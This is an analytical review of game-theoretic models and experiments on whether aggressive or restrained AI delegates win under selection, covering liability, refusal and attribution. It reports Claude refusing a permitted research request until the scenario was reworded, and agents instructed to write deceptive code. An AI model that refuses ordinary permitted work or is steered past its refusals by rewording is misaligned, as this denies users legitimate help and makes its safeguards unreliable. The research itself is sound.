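| 20% | 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the moral AI makes both groups better off, but selfish users gain more because they exploit the people who adopt it. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer, which makes the moral AI less useful to those who remain. When conditional cooperators fall to a sixth of the population, nobody uses it and everyone defects again. Without the moral AI, both groups would have kept earning 1, and conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40% of the population.

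Hendrycks also expects constrained AIs to lose, but for nearly the opposite reason. In Ao and Wu's model, users want the constraint because it makes others cooperate. Demand disappears because the constraint also benefits selfish users, who gradually replace those who wanted it.

The evolving population here consists of people, so the process could be slow if it depends on changes in their character. It could be much faster among firms if exploited firms go bankrupt or copy more profitable rivals.

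The moral AI also resembles a dove more than a retaliator, since it cooperates even when it can see that the other user has kept the option to defect. If it instead cooperated only with copies of itself and defected against everyone else, its users would get 3 from each other and 1 from users of the unconstrained AI, who would get 1 from everyone. Even a selfish user would then have a reason to adopt it. Ao and Wu don't model this version, but they note earlier work showing that programs able to inspect each other can sustain cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma.

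Ao and Wu test whether their result holds under two imperfections. If users see each other's AI only 80% of the time, the constraint reassures fewer people, and demand for the moral AI disappears when conditional cooperators fall to 21%. If users always see the AI but its constraint fails 10% of the time, demand lasts until conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5%. Occasional failures make the moral AI more attractive because its users sometimes get a chance to defect while others still trust it. A slightly unreliable constraint therefore stays in use longer and leaves fewer conditional cooperators at the end.

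### Refusing to deal

In Ao and Wu's third extension, users can walk away after seeing each other's AI. If either does, both get a payoff between the 0 from being exploited and the 3 from mutual cooperation. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. A selfish user who switched to the unconstrained AI would find nobody to exploit, so selfish users adopt the moral AI too. Selfish users and conditional cooperators then both get 3, and selection no longer works against the cooperators.

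There are other equilibria too. Selfish users do at least as well as conditional cooperators in every equilibrium, and better in some. If the payoff from walking away is 0.5, selfish users can have an advantage even when conditional cooperators are only 10% of the population. Without the right to refuse, nobody would use the moral AI at that share, and both types would get the same payoff. So the right to refuse can remove the exploitation or prolong it. A platform might be able to steer users towards the better equilibrium by making the constrained AI the default and showing who has switched it off.

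Refusal also works only against harm that requires the victim's participation. A supplier can decline to trade with a delegate known for cheating, but a firm can't prevent an attack on its server by refusing to deal with the attacker. It can only refuse to do other business with the attacker afterwards.

Suppose nearly all delegates are doves, with V = 2 and C = 4, and each contest comes with ordinary trade worth 4 to each side. A delegate that attacks a dove gets 1 more than it would by sharing. If more than a quarter of trading partners boycott attackers, an attacker loses more in trade than it gains by attacking. But boycotters also lose trade unless they can easily find another partner, so each may prefer to leave the boycott to others.

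### Making the owner pay

The law can make aggression costly to an owner even if customers don't care about it. Let L be the average amount that an owner pays in damages or fines for each contest in which its delegate attacks first. In hawk-dove, if hawks pay L in every contest, the stable share of hawks falls from V/C to

(V − 2L)/C.

With V = 2 and C = 4, an L of 0.5 halves the share of hawks to 25%, and an L of 1 removes them. In general, hawks disappear when L reaches V/2, the amount a hawk gains by attacking a dove instead of sharing. With V = 4 and C = 2, every delegate remains a hawk while L is below 1, and hawks disappear only when L reaches 2.

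L is an average, so it depends on how often victims can prove who attacked them. If they succeed one time in ten, an L of 1 requires damages of 10 per proven attack, or five times the value of the prize. An owner with only 4 to lose couldn't pay that in full and would face an L of at most 0.4. If every owner were in that position, hawks would make up 30% of the population.

Much less liability is needed when many delegates retaliate. In the illustrative first-strike model with s = 0.7, a lone attacker among retaliators gets 1.1, compared with 1 for holding back, so an L above 0.1 is enough to stop attackers from spreading when they are rare.

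But the law must distinguish the attacker from the defender. If the law fined both sides of a fight 0.5, a retaliator attacked by a hawk would average −1.5 instead of −1, while a dove that ran away would still get 0. Doves would then replace retaliators 50% faster while hawks were present, so the rule would slowly remove the agents that make attacking unprofitable.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen the effect of liability. If an insurer charges every owner the same premium and covers all damages, another attack costs the owner nothing. Insurance that compensates owners whose delegates lose fights can also encourage fighting, because it lowers C as a backup does.

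Insurance discourages aggression if the insurer tests delegates and charges more for those that attack first. In hawk-dove with V = 2 and C = 4, the extra premium would have to reach 1 per contest to remove hawks. Buyers may respond to a higher premium more readily than to the small chance of a lawsuit. An insurer that covers thousands of copies of a delegate could also notice that the delegate attacks once in ten thousand dealings, which a single owner probably would not.

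## Which dispositions win when strategies written by language models compete?

Theorists chose the payoffs in the earlier models. Since 2025, researchers have also measured payoffs by asking language models to write strategies, playing the strategies against each other and letting the successful ones multiply.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 1,000 rounds. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote sets of 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain English, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into programs.

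Willis and colleagues used three styles of prompt. In the direct prompt, they explained the game. In the scenario prompt, they described a situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and only afterwards asked the model to adapt its plan to the game. In the refining prompt, they asked the model to criticise and then rewrite the strategy it had written for the direct prompt. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for one scenario, about academics who could share or hide their findings, but it stopped refusing when Willis and colleagues changed the academics to commercial engineers.

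The aggressive strategies typically opened by defecting. The cooperative and neutral ones opened by cooperating and then roughly followed tit-for-tat, so they were retaliators rather than doves. With the direct prompt, ChatGPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in almost every round, but with aggressive ones in only 37% of rounds. If defection counts as an attack, the experiment compares preemptive aggression with conditional restraint.

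### Stable but unlikely to spread

These are the average payoffs per round for ChatGPT-4o's strategies with the direct prompt:

| Opponent | Payoff to aggressive | Payoff to cooperative | Payoff to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Cooperative | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Neutral | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Aggression is the best reply to an aggressive opponent, scoring 1.81 where the alternatives score 1.55, so an aggressive population is evolutionarily stable. An aggressive agent among cooperative ones beats each of them 2.09 to 1.55. But the cooperative agents score 3.00 against each other, so the aggressive agent falls behind the population when there are at least three competitors.

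Willis and colleagues tested which disposition would spread by putting 12 agents through a Moran process, in which copies of successful agents gradually replace others. Every agent played every other, and in each match it used a strategy drawn at random from its type's 25 strategies. When runs started with four agents of each type, the aggressive ones took over in 14 of 100, compared with the 33 expected by chance. When runs started with eight aggressive agents and two of each other type, the aggressive ones took over in 66 of 100, compared with the 67 expected by chance.

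The payoff table explains both results. With four aggressive agents, each averages 2.08 per round and the others average 2.47. With eight, both groups average 1.94, so the second experiment happened to start exactly at the tipping point. (In a very large population, the tipping point would be 76%.) Let Rⱼ be the others' average payoff divided by the aggressive agents' when j agents are aggressive. The chance that aggression takes over from a start of i aggressive agents is then

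(1 + R₁ + R₁R₂ + … + R₁R₂⋯Rᵢ₋₁) / (1 + R₁ + R₁R₂ + … + R₁R₂⋯R₁₁).

If all payoffs were equal, every R would be 1 and the chance would be i/12. With the payoffs above, the formula gives 21% from four aggressive agents and 61% from eight. The observed 14% and 66% are within the range expected from random variation in 100 runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies were less effective. With the direct prompt, they scored only 1.42 against cooperative strategies. They took over in 4% of runs that started with four aggressive agents and 36% of runs that started with eight. Aggression was still the best reply to aggression, but in a large population it would have outscored cooperation only if more than about 93% of agents were aggressive.

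### Eight newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested models from four Chinese laboratories, using GPT-5.4 Mini to turn all their strategies into code. In the earlier replication, each model had coded its own strategies, so a model that coded badly could have looked more or less aggressive than it was.

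In the noisy versions, each player's move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite in every round. The table shows the percentage of runs in which aggression took over, with results for the direct, scenario and refining prompts in that order:

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, noise | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 5 / 23 | 24 / 28 / 29 | 12 / 32 / 59 | 60 / 64 / 62 |
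| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 / 24 / 21 | 20 / 40 / 36 | 24 / 65 / 56 | 61 / 77 / 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 / 19 / 27 | 31 / 36 / 32 | 36 / 60 / 62 | 63 / 70 / 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 12 / 4 | 14 / 31 / 25 | 22 / 46 / 28 | 52 / 66 / 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 / 13 / 16 | 42 / 40 / 38 | 37 / 48 / 44 | 75 / 72 / 74 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 / 14 / 12 | 44 / 31 / 29 | 19 / 36 / 43 | 77 / 67 / 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 / 18 / 13 | 28 / 31 / 25 | 17 / 57 / 38 | 59 / 63 / 55 |
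| GLM-5.1 | 8 / 21 / 23 | 35 / 41 / 35 | 45 / 70 / 55 | 72 / 80 / 66 |
| Average | 13 | 32 | 42 | 66 |
| Chance alone | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

Without noise, restraint had an advantage in almost every case. For the four American models, aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs from a balanced start, and even with an aggressive majority it took over no more often than chance would predict. Among the Chinese models, only GLM-5.1 with the scenario prompt had aggression take over in more than 67% of runs, and only slightly more.

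With noise and an aggressive majority, the American models' aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs. Three of the twelve results were above 67%, though the replication's text reports only two. The third was 70%, close enough to 67% that the difference could be luck. Among the Chinese models, six of twelve results were above chance.

The Chinese models differed more from each other than from the American ones as a group. With the direct prompt, a balanced start and no noise, takeovers ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and both groups averaged 5%. Zúñiga Bolívar also had DeepSeek V4 recode about a tenth of the strategies, which changed aggression's share in the balanced, noiseless runs by at most 4 percentage points. In five of the twelve cases, the most frequent winner switched between cooperative and neutral, but those two labels describe nearly the same behaviour,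 so the switch matters little.

Which company made a model is a poor predictor of how the model will do. The two Google models in the table differ considerably, and rankings can reverse between games. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give up resources to help others, and each new generation wrote its strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. But in the newer experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four American models.

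### How much luck matters with twelve agents

With the direct prompt, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, and its cooperative strategies stopped cooperating with them after the first round. Over 1,000 rounds against a cooperative agent, an aggressive agent therefore scored 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999, an average of 1.004 per round. Two cooperative agents playing each other each scored 3 per round.

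Even so, aggression took over in 19% of runs that started with eight aggressive agents, although those agents initially averaged a payoff of 1.00 per round and the others 1.54. The formula above predicts 20% for these payoffs, and 1% for runs that start with four aggressive agents, which is what Zúñiga Bolívar observed. In a much larger population with the same starting shares, aggression would almost never take over.

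Running the process 500 times measures this luck accurately but doesn't remove it. It also doesn't show how results would vary if the models wrote new strategies, because all the runs for a given model, prompt and noise level draw on the same 75 strategies. An early version of the American results used only 21 strategies for one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompts and 7 for another. Zúñiga Bolívar later completed the sets, and his main conclusions didn't change.

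Selection in these experiments also acts only on the three labels. An agent draws a new strategy for each match, so an unusually good aggressive strategy can't spread at the expense of the 24 others in its set. Willis and colleagues chose this design to study typical behaviour. Owners of real delegates would copy the best aggressive or restrained agent they could find, rather than an average one. The strategies also stay fixed during a run, so aggressive agents can't adapt to the retaliators they meet.

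### Why noise helps aggressive agents

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise lets aggressive agents get away with an occasional defection. If an opponent suddenly defects after a long period of cooperation, it must be trying to exploit you when there is no noise, but when there is noise it may have made a mistake, so a retaliator has less reason to hit back.

Their payoffs only partly support this. Noise raised aggressive strategies' payoff against cooperative ones in four of six comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.24 per round, and lowered it in the other two. But it reduced the payoff cooperative strategies got from each other in all six. With the direct prompt, that payoff fell from 3.00 to 2.62 for ChatGPT-4o and from 2.99 to 2.07 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cooperative strategies lost more against each other than aggressive strategies gained against them with the direct and refining prompts, but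 less with the scenario prompt.

Some of the damage from noise is unavoidable. Two agents that always try to cooperate get 2.89 per round instead of 3 when a tenth of their moves go wrong. Two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25, the same as if both chose at random, because each accidental defection starts a series of reprisals that lasts until another accident interrupts it. With the direct prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies averaged even less, while ChatGPT-4o's were evidently more forgiving. Noise raises the payoff from mutual aggression, since two agents that always try to defect sometimes cooperate by mistake and get 1.29 instead of 1.

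Restraint therefore loses much of its advantage. For the eight newer models, noise raised the average rate at which aggressive strategies took over from 13% to 32% in balanced populations and from 42% to 66% in those with an aggressive majority. These rates are close to the 33% and 67% expected by chance, so on average selection barely favoured either disposition under noise, although it favoured aggression for some models. The models wrote separate strategies for the noisy game, so part of the change may come from how they tried to deal with noise.

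Qwen3-Max changed the most, from 1% to 44% in balanced populations with the direct prompt. Strategies that never forgive work very well against deliberate attackers but can ruin each other after one mistake. Better records of what happened might protect restraint among delegates as much as a stronger ability to retaliate would.

### What refining a strategy changes

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy raised the payoffs of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones in all eight newer models. Willis and colleagues, who had found the same with ChatGPT-4o, warned that this could make aggression more viable. They attributed the higher payoffs to aggressive strategies cooperating more after the rewrite, which suggests that some had become less aggressive.

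For example, refinement made Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative and aggressive strategies behave more alike. The cooperative strategies cooperated 56 percentage points more often than the aggressive ones before refinement, and 16 points more often afterwards. Two aggressive agents playing each other scored 2.43 per round after refinement, up from 1.00. Aggressive agents took over in 23% of balanced runs, up from 2%, but the refined agents mostly did not behave aggressively. If the two labels had described identical behaviour, "aggressive" agents would have taken over in 33% of runs by chance.

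Gemini 2.5 Flash responded differently to refinement. Its aggressive and cooperative strategies were still 52 points apart, compared with 61 before, but the aggressive ones became better at exploiting others. Before refinement, aggressive and cooperative strategies each got 1.24 per round when they played each other. Afterward, the aggressive ones got 2.29 and the cooperative ones got 1.47. Takeovers in balanced runs rose from 2% to 21%, and the resulting populations averaged only 1.49. The two models' takeover rates are nearly equal, but only Gemini's reflects more effective aggression. Researchers therefore need to report how the winning strategies behave as well as which label won.

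### When the game may end soon

In a thousand-round match, retaliators have plenty of time to make an attack unprofitable. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied match length in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They used the same payoffs, but the language models chose each move during play and knew the chance that the match would end after each round.

Suppose another round follows with probability w. Against a tit-for-tat player, always cooperating earns 3/(1 − w) in total and always defecting earns 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation earns more only if w is above one half. In the three main settings, this gives:

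| Chance that the match ends after each round | Total from always cooperating | Total from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Most of the tournaments began with 24 agents, two for each of ten classic strategies and two for each of two language models. The more successful types gained copies over five phases. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from two agents to 16. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and was extinct by the third phase. The other eight survivors were copies of a tit-for-tat variant that opens by defecting. The 24 survivors would have defected against each other almost constantly and earned about 1 point per round.

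Gemini came close to conditional restraint in the tournament where the chance of ending was 10%, finishing slightly behind GPT-4o mini with two agents to its three. Gemini cooperated in 99% of rounds that followed mutual cooperation and in only 3% of rounds after an opponent had exploited it. The same model can therefore retaliate in long relationships and attack first in short ones. Copying the most successful delegate from a market with long relationships may spread an agent that would attack strangers.

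Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small and now outdated models. They also rounded the number of copies of each type to a whole number. A type with two copies needed to score about 12% above average to gain a third, so smaller advantages usually had no effect. This may help explain why the population didn't change in one of the tournaments with a 25% chance of ending, which they describe as an equilibrium "sweet spot".

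*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models in four social dilemmas and found that, like Gemini, they consistently defected when they played only once. The researchers then added one of four arrangements: repeated play, access to other players' records, a mediator that could play for anyone who delegated to it, or contracts that made payments depend on what each side did. With these in place, selection for higher payoffs made cooperation more common. Contracts and mediators worked best, and cooperation under repeated play fell sharply when models faced a series of different partners instead of the same one.

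### Strategies that opponents can read

In the experiments so far, an agent could learn about its opponent only from the opponent's moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let programs read each other's source code. The language model Kimi K2 wrote the programs under one of three instructions: only maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or use deception where it helps. After each program had played ten rounds, the model saw the opponent's code and the results and could rewrite its own program, for a total of ten versions.

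Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable, so the starting mix determined which would win. They think the cooperative type may have succeeded because tit-for-tat works well and is easy to write. Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents.

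The result was different in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains a point for taking a coin of its own colour, and the opponent loses two points when the player takes one of the opponent's. From every starting mix, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. This game is closer to a conflict over resources, because one player can directly damage the other, and effective retaliation is harder to program. However, the payoffs come from one model and ten runs per pairing. The payoff-maximising agents also mixed exploitation with defence, so they weren't simply aggressive.

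The programs inspected each other's code most in the first version and much less afterwards, relying more on the opponent's past moves. Reading code is also unreliable. In a separate test, models had to predict whether each of 239 programs would cooperate throughout ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 84% of the time when all the names in the code were scrambled.

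In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), strategies are short documents in plain English instead of code. One player has 60 units and decides whether to share them equally or take them all, after reading the other's strategy. The roles then reverse. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what each strategy would do. The value of receiving v units is ln(1 + v), so taking everything gains a player ln 61 − ln 31 = 0.68 compared with sharing, while losing the other player's half share lowers its payoff by ln 31 = 3.43. An agent that takes everything once and is refused a share once in return therefore loses about five times what it gained.

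Among nine strategies, the one that always took everything came last, with 40.4 points. The winner, with 59.1, shared only with those that would share with it. The strategy that always shared earned 48.1, partly because a strategy called Cooperation coalition took from agents that shared with exploiters. When Glass simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starting mixes, the agents that always shared went practically extinct in about 80% of them. In the rest they survived, protected by a strategy that punished anyone who would exploit them.

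Retaliators become vulnerable to attackers when the population drifts towards doves. Cooperation coalition removes that danger by punishing agents that never punish, even though they have harmed nobody. The protective strategy does not punish harmless agents, but it needed a larger initial share than its rival to win.

Glass's rules banned secret handshakes, so the tournament doesn't show whether readable strategies would help groups of agents recognise each other. To check the judgements, Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeat them, and their decisions matched the original ones in 79 and 78 of 81 cases, respectively. These are the newest models in any of the experiments above, but they only interpreted strategies, so none of these experiments tested how strategies they wrote themselves would do under selection.

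### Attacks that cannot be answered

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a defection never prevents the victim from defecting in the next round. First-strike success, s, is in effect zero. Suppose instead that an opening defection disabled the opponent for the rest of the match with probability s, leaving the attacker with 5 points in every round. If it failed, both sides would defect from then on and get about 1. Over 1,000 rounds, the attacker would average about

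5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s,

which exceeds the 3 points from mutual cooperation when s is above one half. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies, among the least successful in the noiseless experiment, would then do better than its cooperative ones from the start. If disabled agents also dropped out of the population, aggression could probably spread at a lower value of s, because each successful attack would remove a competitor.

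Chupilkin's attack-or-wait game comes closer to this situation because the first attack ends play, but it does not include selection. Combining the two designs would show whether restraint still has an advantage when retaliation can come too late. The experiment should use a population much larger than 12, let successful strategies spread individually and include a control with random copying.

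## Does restraint survive when no one can tell who did the harm?

In a contest between two agents, a retaliator knows who attacked it. But software agents can act through shared servers, borrowed accounts or thousands of identical copies, so a retaliator may see only the damage and not know whom to strike back at.

Suppose a retaliator traces an attack with probability a. If it succeeds, an ordinary fight follows. If it fails, the attacker keeps the whole prize. A lone attacker among retaliators then averages

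(1 − a)V + a(V − C)/2,

compared with V/2 for sharing, so attacking pays when a is below V/(V + C). With V = 2 and C = 4, that is one third. For the attacker, an untraceable attack is as good as a first strike that disables the target, and the two problems compound. If half of first strikes succeed, which retaliators could otherwise withstand, they have to trace more than two thirds of the attacks they survive.

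### Punishing a whole group

In a group, agents may have no way to punish one member without hurting the rest. In a public goods game, each of n members keeps 1 unit or contributes it to a pool, and the game doubles the pool and divides it equally among all members. If all contribute, each gets 2, and if nobody does, each gets 1. But a contributor gets back only 2/n of its own unit. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) calls this fraction the marginal per-capita return. If members can't single out a free-rider, they can punish it only by withholding their own contributions.

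| | Group of 4 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Return on one's own contribution | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Gain per round from free-riding | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| What one member's withdrawal costs the free-rider | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Withdrawals needed to cancel the free-rider's gain | 1 | 31 |
| Share of the harm to others that falls on the free-rider | 1/3 | 1/63 |

A strict rule could still deter free-riding in the larger group. If all members permanently stop contributing after a single defection, the free-rider gains 0.97 once and then loses 1 in every later round. But one mistake also ends cooperation. If each member accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds, a group of four gets through a round without a mistake 96% of the time, and a group of 64 only 53% of the time. Under a more tolerant rule, cooperation survives mistakes, but free-riders go unpunished.

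### What users copy

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games of this kind and then turn them into programs. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies under instructions to be collective (or a synonym such as altruistic) and 512 to be selfish (or a synonym such as opportunistic). Games lasted 20 rounds, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in each round.

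The first game was the public goods game above. In the second, a collective-risk game, each player kept or gave 1 unit, and everyone received 2 if at least half the group gave. In the third, players harvested a common stock that could regrow, and restrained players took half as much as intensive ones. The stock recovered fully if everyone was restrained and vanished for good if everyone harvested intensively.

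Willis, Zhao and colleagues then simulated 512 users whose assistants played in random groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, every user compared results with one random peer and could copy that peer's model and instruction. Users copied an equally paid peer half the time and a better-paid one more often. A few switched at random. These are the averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs:

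| | Public goods, 4 | Collective risk, 4 | Common stock, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Collective risk, 64 | Common stock, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | 13% | 6% | 7% | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Claude, selfish | 24% | 31% | 1% | 8% | 5% | 38% |
| Gemini, collective | 17% | 4% | 43% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Gemini, selfish | 27% | 13% | 41% | 16% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT, collective | 9% | 9% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
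| GPT, selfish | 9% | 38% | 2% | 65% | 80% | 29% |
| All collective users | 40% | 18% | 56% | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Welfare is 0% for the worst total payoff the group could get and 100% for the best. In groups of 64, selfish users made up at least 81% of the population, and welfare was low in all three games. In the collective-risk game it was 23%, slightly below the 24% that a group would score if nobody gave anything.

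Groups of four did much better, but in the collective-risk game only 18% of users remained collective. Once half the group gives, further gifts achieve nothing, and a giver gets 2 while a free-rider gets 3. The collective strategies tended to give more than necessary, so others could free-ride without causing the disaster. Welfare was still 57%, compared with 14% if nobody had given.

The same instructions produced different strategies from different models. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies often opened by contributing, and groups made up only of them still did well, while groups of GPT's selfish strategies came close to the worst possible result. With the common stock, even Gemini's collective strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare in groups of 64. Claude's typical collective strategy always contributed if at least half of the other members had done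 so in the previous round, so in a group of 64 it would let 31 free-riders go unpunished.

The number of selfish users is a poor measure of harm. When Willis, Zhao and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to differences in payoff, the share of collective users in the four-player common-stock game fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies had become dominant, and they harvested with restraint in small groups. In the public goods game, the same change lowered both the collective share, from 40% to 18%, and welfare, from 65% to 49%.

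### Competition between small groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues suggest that selection between groups sustained cooperation in groups of four. Selfish members usually earn more than the others in their own group. But some small groups happen to contain no selfish members, and these can earn so much that cooperators earn more than selfish agents on average across all groups.

Suppose a restrained agent contributes in the first round of the public goods game and continues only while everyone else contributes, and a selfish agent never contributes. Over 20 rounds, a restrained agent in a fully restrained group of four gets 40. A selfish agent in its place would get 21.5, because the others would stop after one round. If any of its three partners is selfish, an agent gets 0.5 less by being restrained than it would by being selfish. If a share x of the population is restrained, all three of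 an agent's partners are restrained with probability x³, so restraint does better on average when

19x³ > 0.5,

which means when x is above 30%. In groups of 64, all 63 partners have to be restrained, and x has to be above 95%. Competition between groups can thus favour restraint at either size, but at the larger size almost everyone has to be restrained already.

Raising the number of games each agent plays from four to 16 barely changed these averages. The collective share stayed at 40% in the four-player public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% with the common stock. Willis, Zhao and colleagues had reasoned that more games would average out lucky groupings and weaken selection between groups, so luck probably contributed little to the rescue.

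A small group protects restraint only if its members compete with players outside it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a collective-risk game with six players. When those six were the whole population, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least. This is the spite effect of small populations again, in which a player that contributes less gets ahead of the others in its group even if the group fails. When the risk of disaster was high, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share.

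### Why pairs gave a different answer

In the previous section's pairwise experiments, retaliators usually beat aggressive agents unless there was noise. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

The evidence is most direct for group size, because Willis, Zhao and colleagues changed it while keeping the models, instructions and imitation rule the same. But they kept the multiplier at 2, so larger groups also gave each contributor a lower return. Keeping the return at 0.5 in a group of 64 would require a multiplier of 32. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the collapse came from weaker retaliation and how much from a stronger temptation to free-ride.

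Anonymity can't explain the collapse by itself, since players in groups of four were anonymous too. Identifying players would also be of limited use in these games, where the group can't exclude or fine one member. In Huynh and colleagues' game, everyone could see what each player had contributed. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player still reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen stopped contributing in the last round, when it was too late for the others to respond.

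The type of game clearly matters, since the share of collective users in groups of four varied from 18% to 56% across games. Its length might matter too, since the pairwise matches lasted 1,000 rounds instead of 20.

The selection rule seems less important, since the same imitation rule produced 91% welfare in small groups and 15% in large ones. Cooperation has also survived other rules when agents meet in pairs. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on various networks while their prompts multiplied and mutated for 100 generations, and cooperation persisted on every network. When Tewolde and colleagues applied the replicator equation to models in repeated play, the share of the possible gains from cooperation that the models achieved rose from 59% to 99%. The results therefore probably conflict because a retaliator's punishment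 falls entirely on the offender in a pair but mostly on other agents in a large group.

### Is overuse an attack?

Overusing a shared resource can do as much damage as an attack. Willis, Zhao and colleagues cite web crawlers that took down small code-hosting sites with their traffic while collecting training data for language models. The common-stock game models this kind of harm. In a group of four, each member collects 40 units over 20 rounds if all of them always harvest with restraint. If one member never does, it collects 46 and the others get 23 each. In a group of 64, a lone overuser collects 79 and the others still get 39 each, a loss so small that they might not notice it.

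An overuser doesn't choose a victim, and it also damages its own future harvest. It can't disable anyone, and its overuse doesn't lead to a fight with a cost C. The other two games are even less comparable, because a selfish player in them only fails to help. These results are therefore good evidence about agents that crowd a server but weak evidence about agents that would anonymously sabotage a particular rival.

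### Hiding behind a more suspect rival

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models attacks that are hard to attribute. Several potential attackers face one defender, which gets an unreliable signal about whether an attack happened and who did it. The defender wants to retaliate, but only against the guilty party.

Suppose a delegate has three rivals that are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack. One takes 30% of its opportunities and the other two take 10% each. If the delegate is attacked and has no other clues, it should assign a 60% probability to the first rival being guilty and 20% to each of the others. If the first rival starts taking 80% of its opportunities, the probability for each of the others falls to 10%. Those two are then less likely to face retaliation, so they have more reason to attack. One aggressive product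 could therefore make a whole market more aggressive, even if nobody copies it.

Attackers can also plant false clues. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Delegates built on the same model may be mistaken for one another even without planting false clues. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that AI could help investigators process more evidence, but that attribution may become harder if many attackers use similar tools.

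Baliga and colleagues show that better attribution can strengthen or weaken deterrence. Reducing false alarms strengthens it, as does identifying no one instead of the wrong attacker. But detecting more attacks whose source is unclear can weaken it, and so can seeking too much certainty about who is responsible.

### Records, reputations and sanctions

Language models make limited use of reputations. When Tewolde and colleagues gave models a new partner each round and showed them that partner's record, the models achieved 32% of the possible gains from cooperation. Adding the records of the partner's earlier partners lowered this to 23%. Models defected at least 80% of the time against partners that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

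Identified offenders may also escape because punishing them is costly. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, ran a market with 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents that could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. The agents always remembered who had cheated them. Ng and Shen gradually added 16 programs that always cheated, and measured the honest agents' total payoff over 200 rounds:

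| Arrangement | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out both sides of a trade | 1,556 |
| Cutting ties with cheats, using public reputations | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputations only | 1,105 |
| Court that charges a fee per complaint | 852 |
| Paying 1 unit to take 3 from another agent | 685 |

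Ng and Shen think sanctions came last because agents left the punishing to others. That would explain why sanctions did no better than communication alone, but they did much worse, so the sanctions themselves may have done damage. Each arrangement was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The poor result for contracts conflicts with the findings of Tewolde and colleagues, in which contracts were the most effective arrangement in simpler games.

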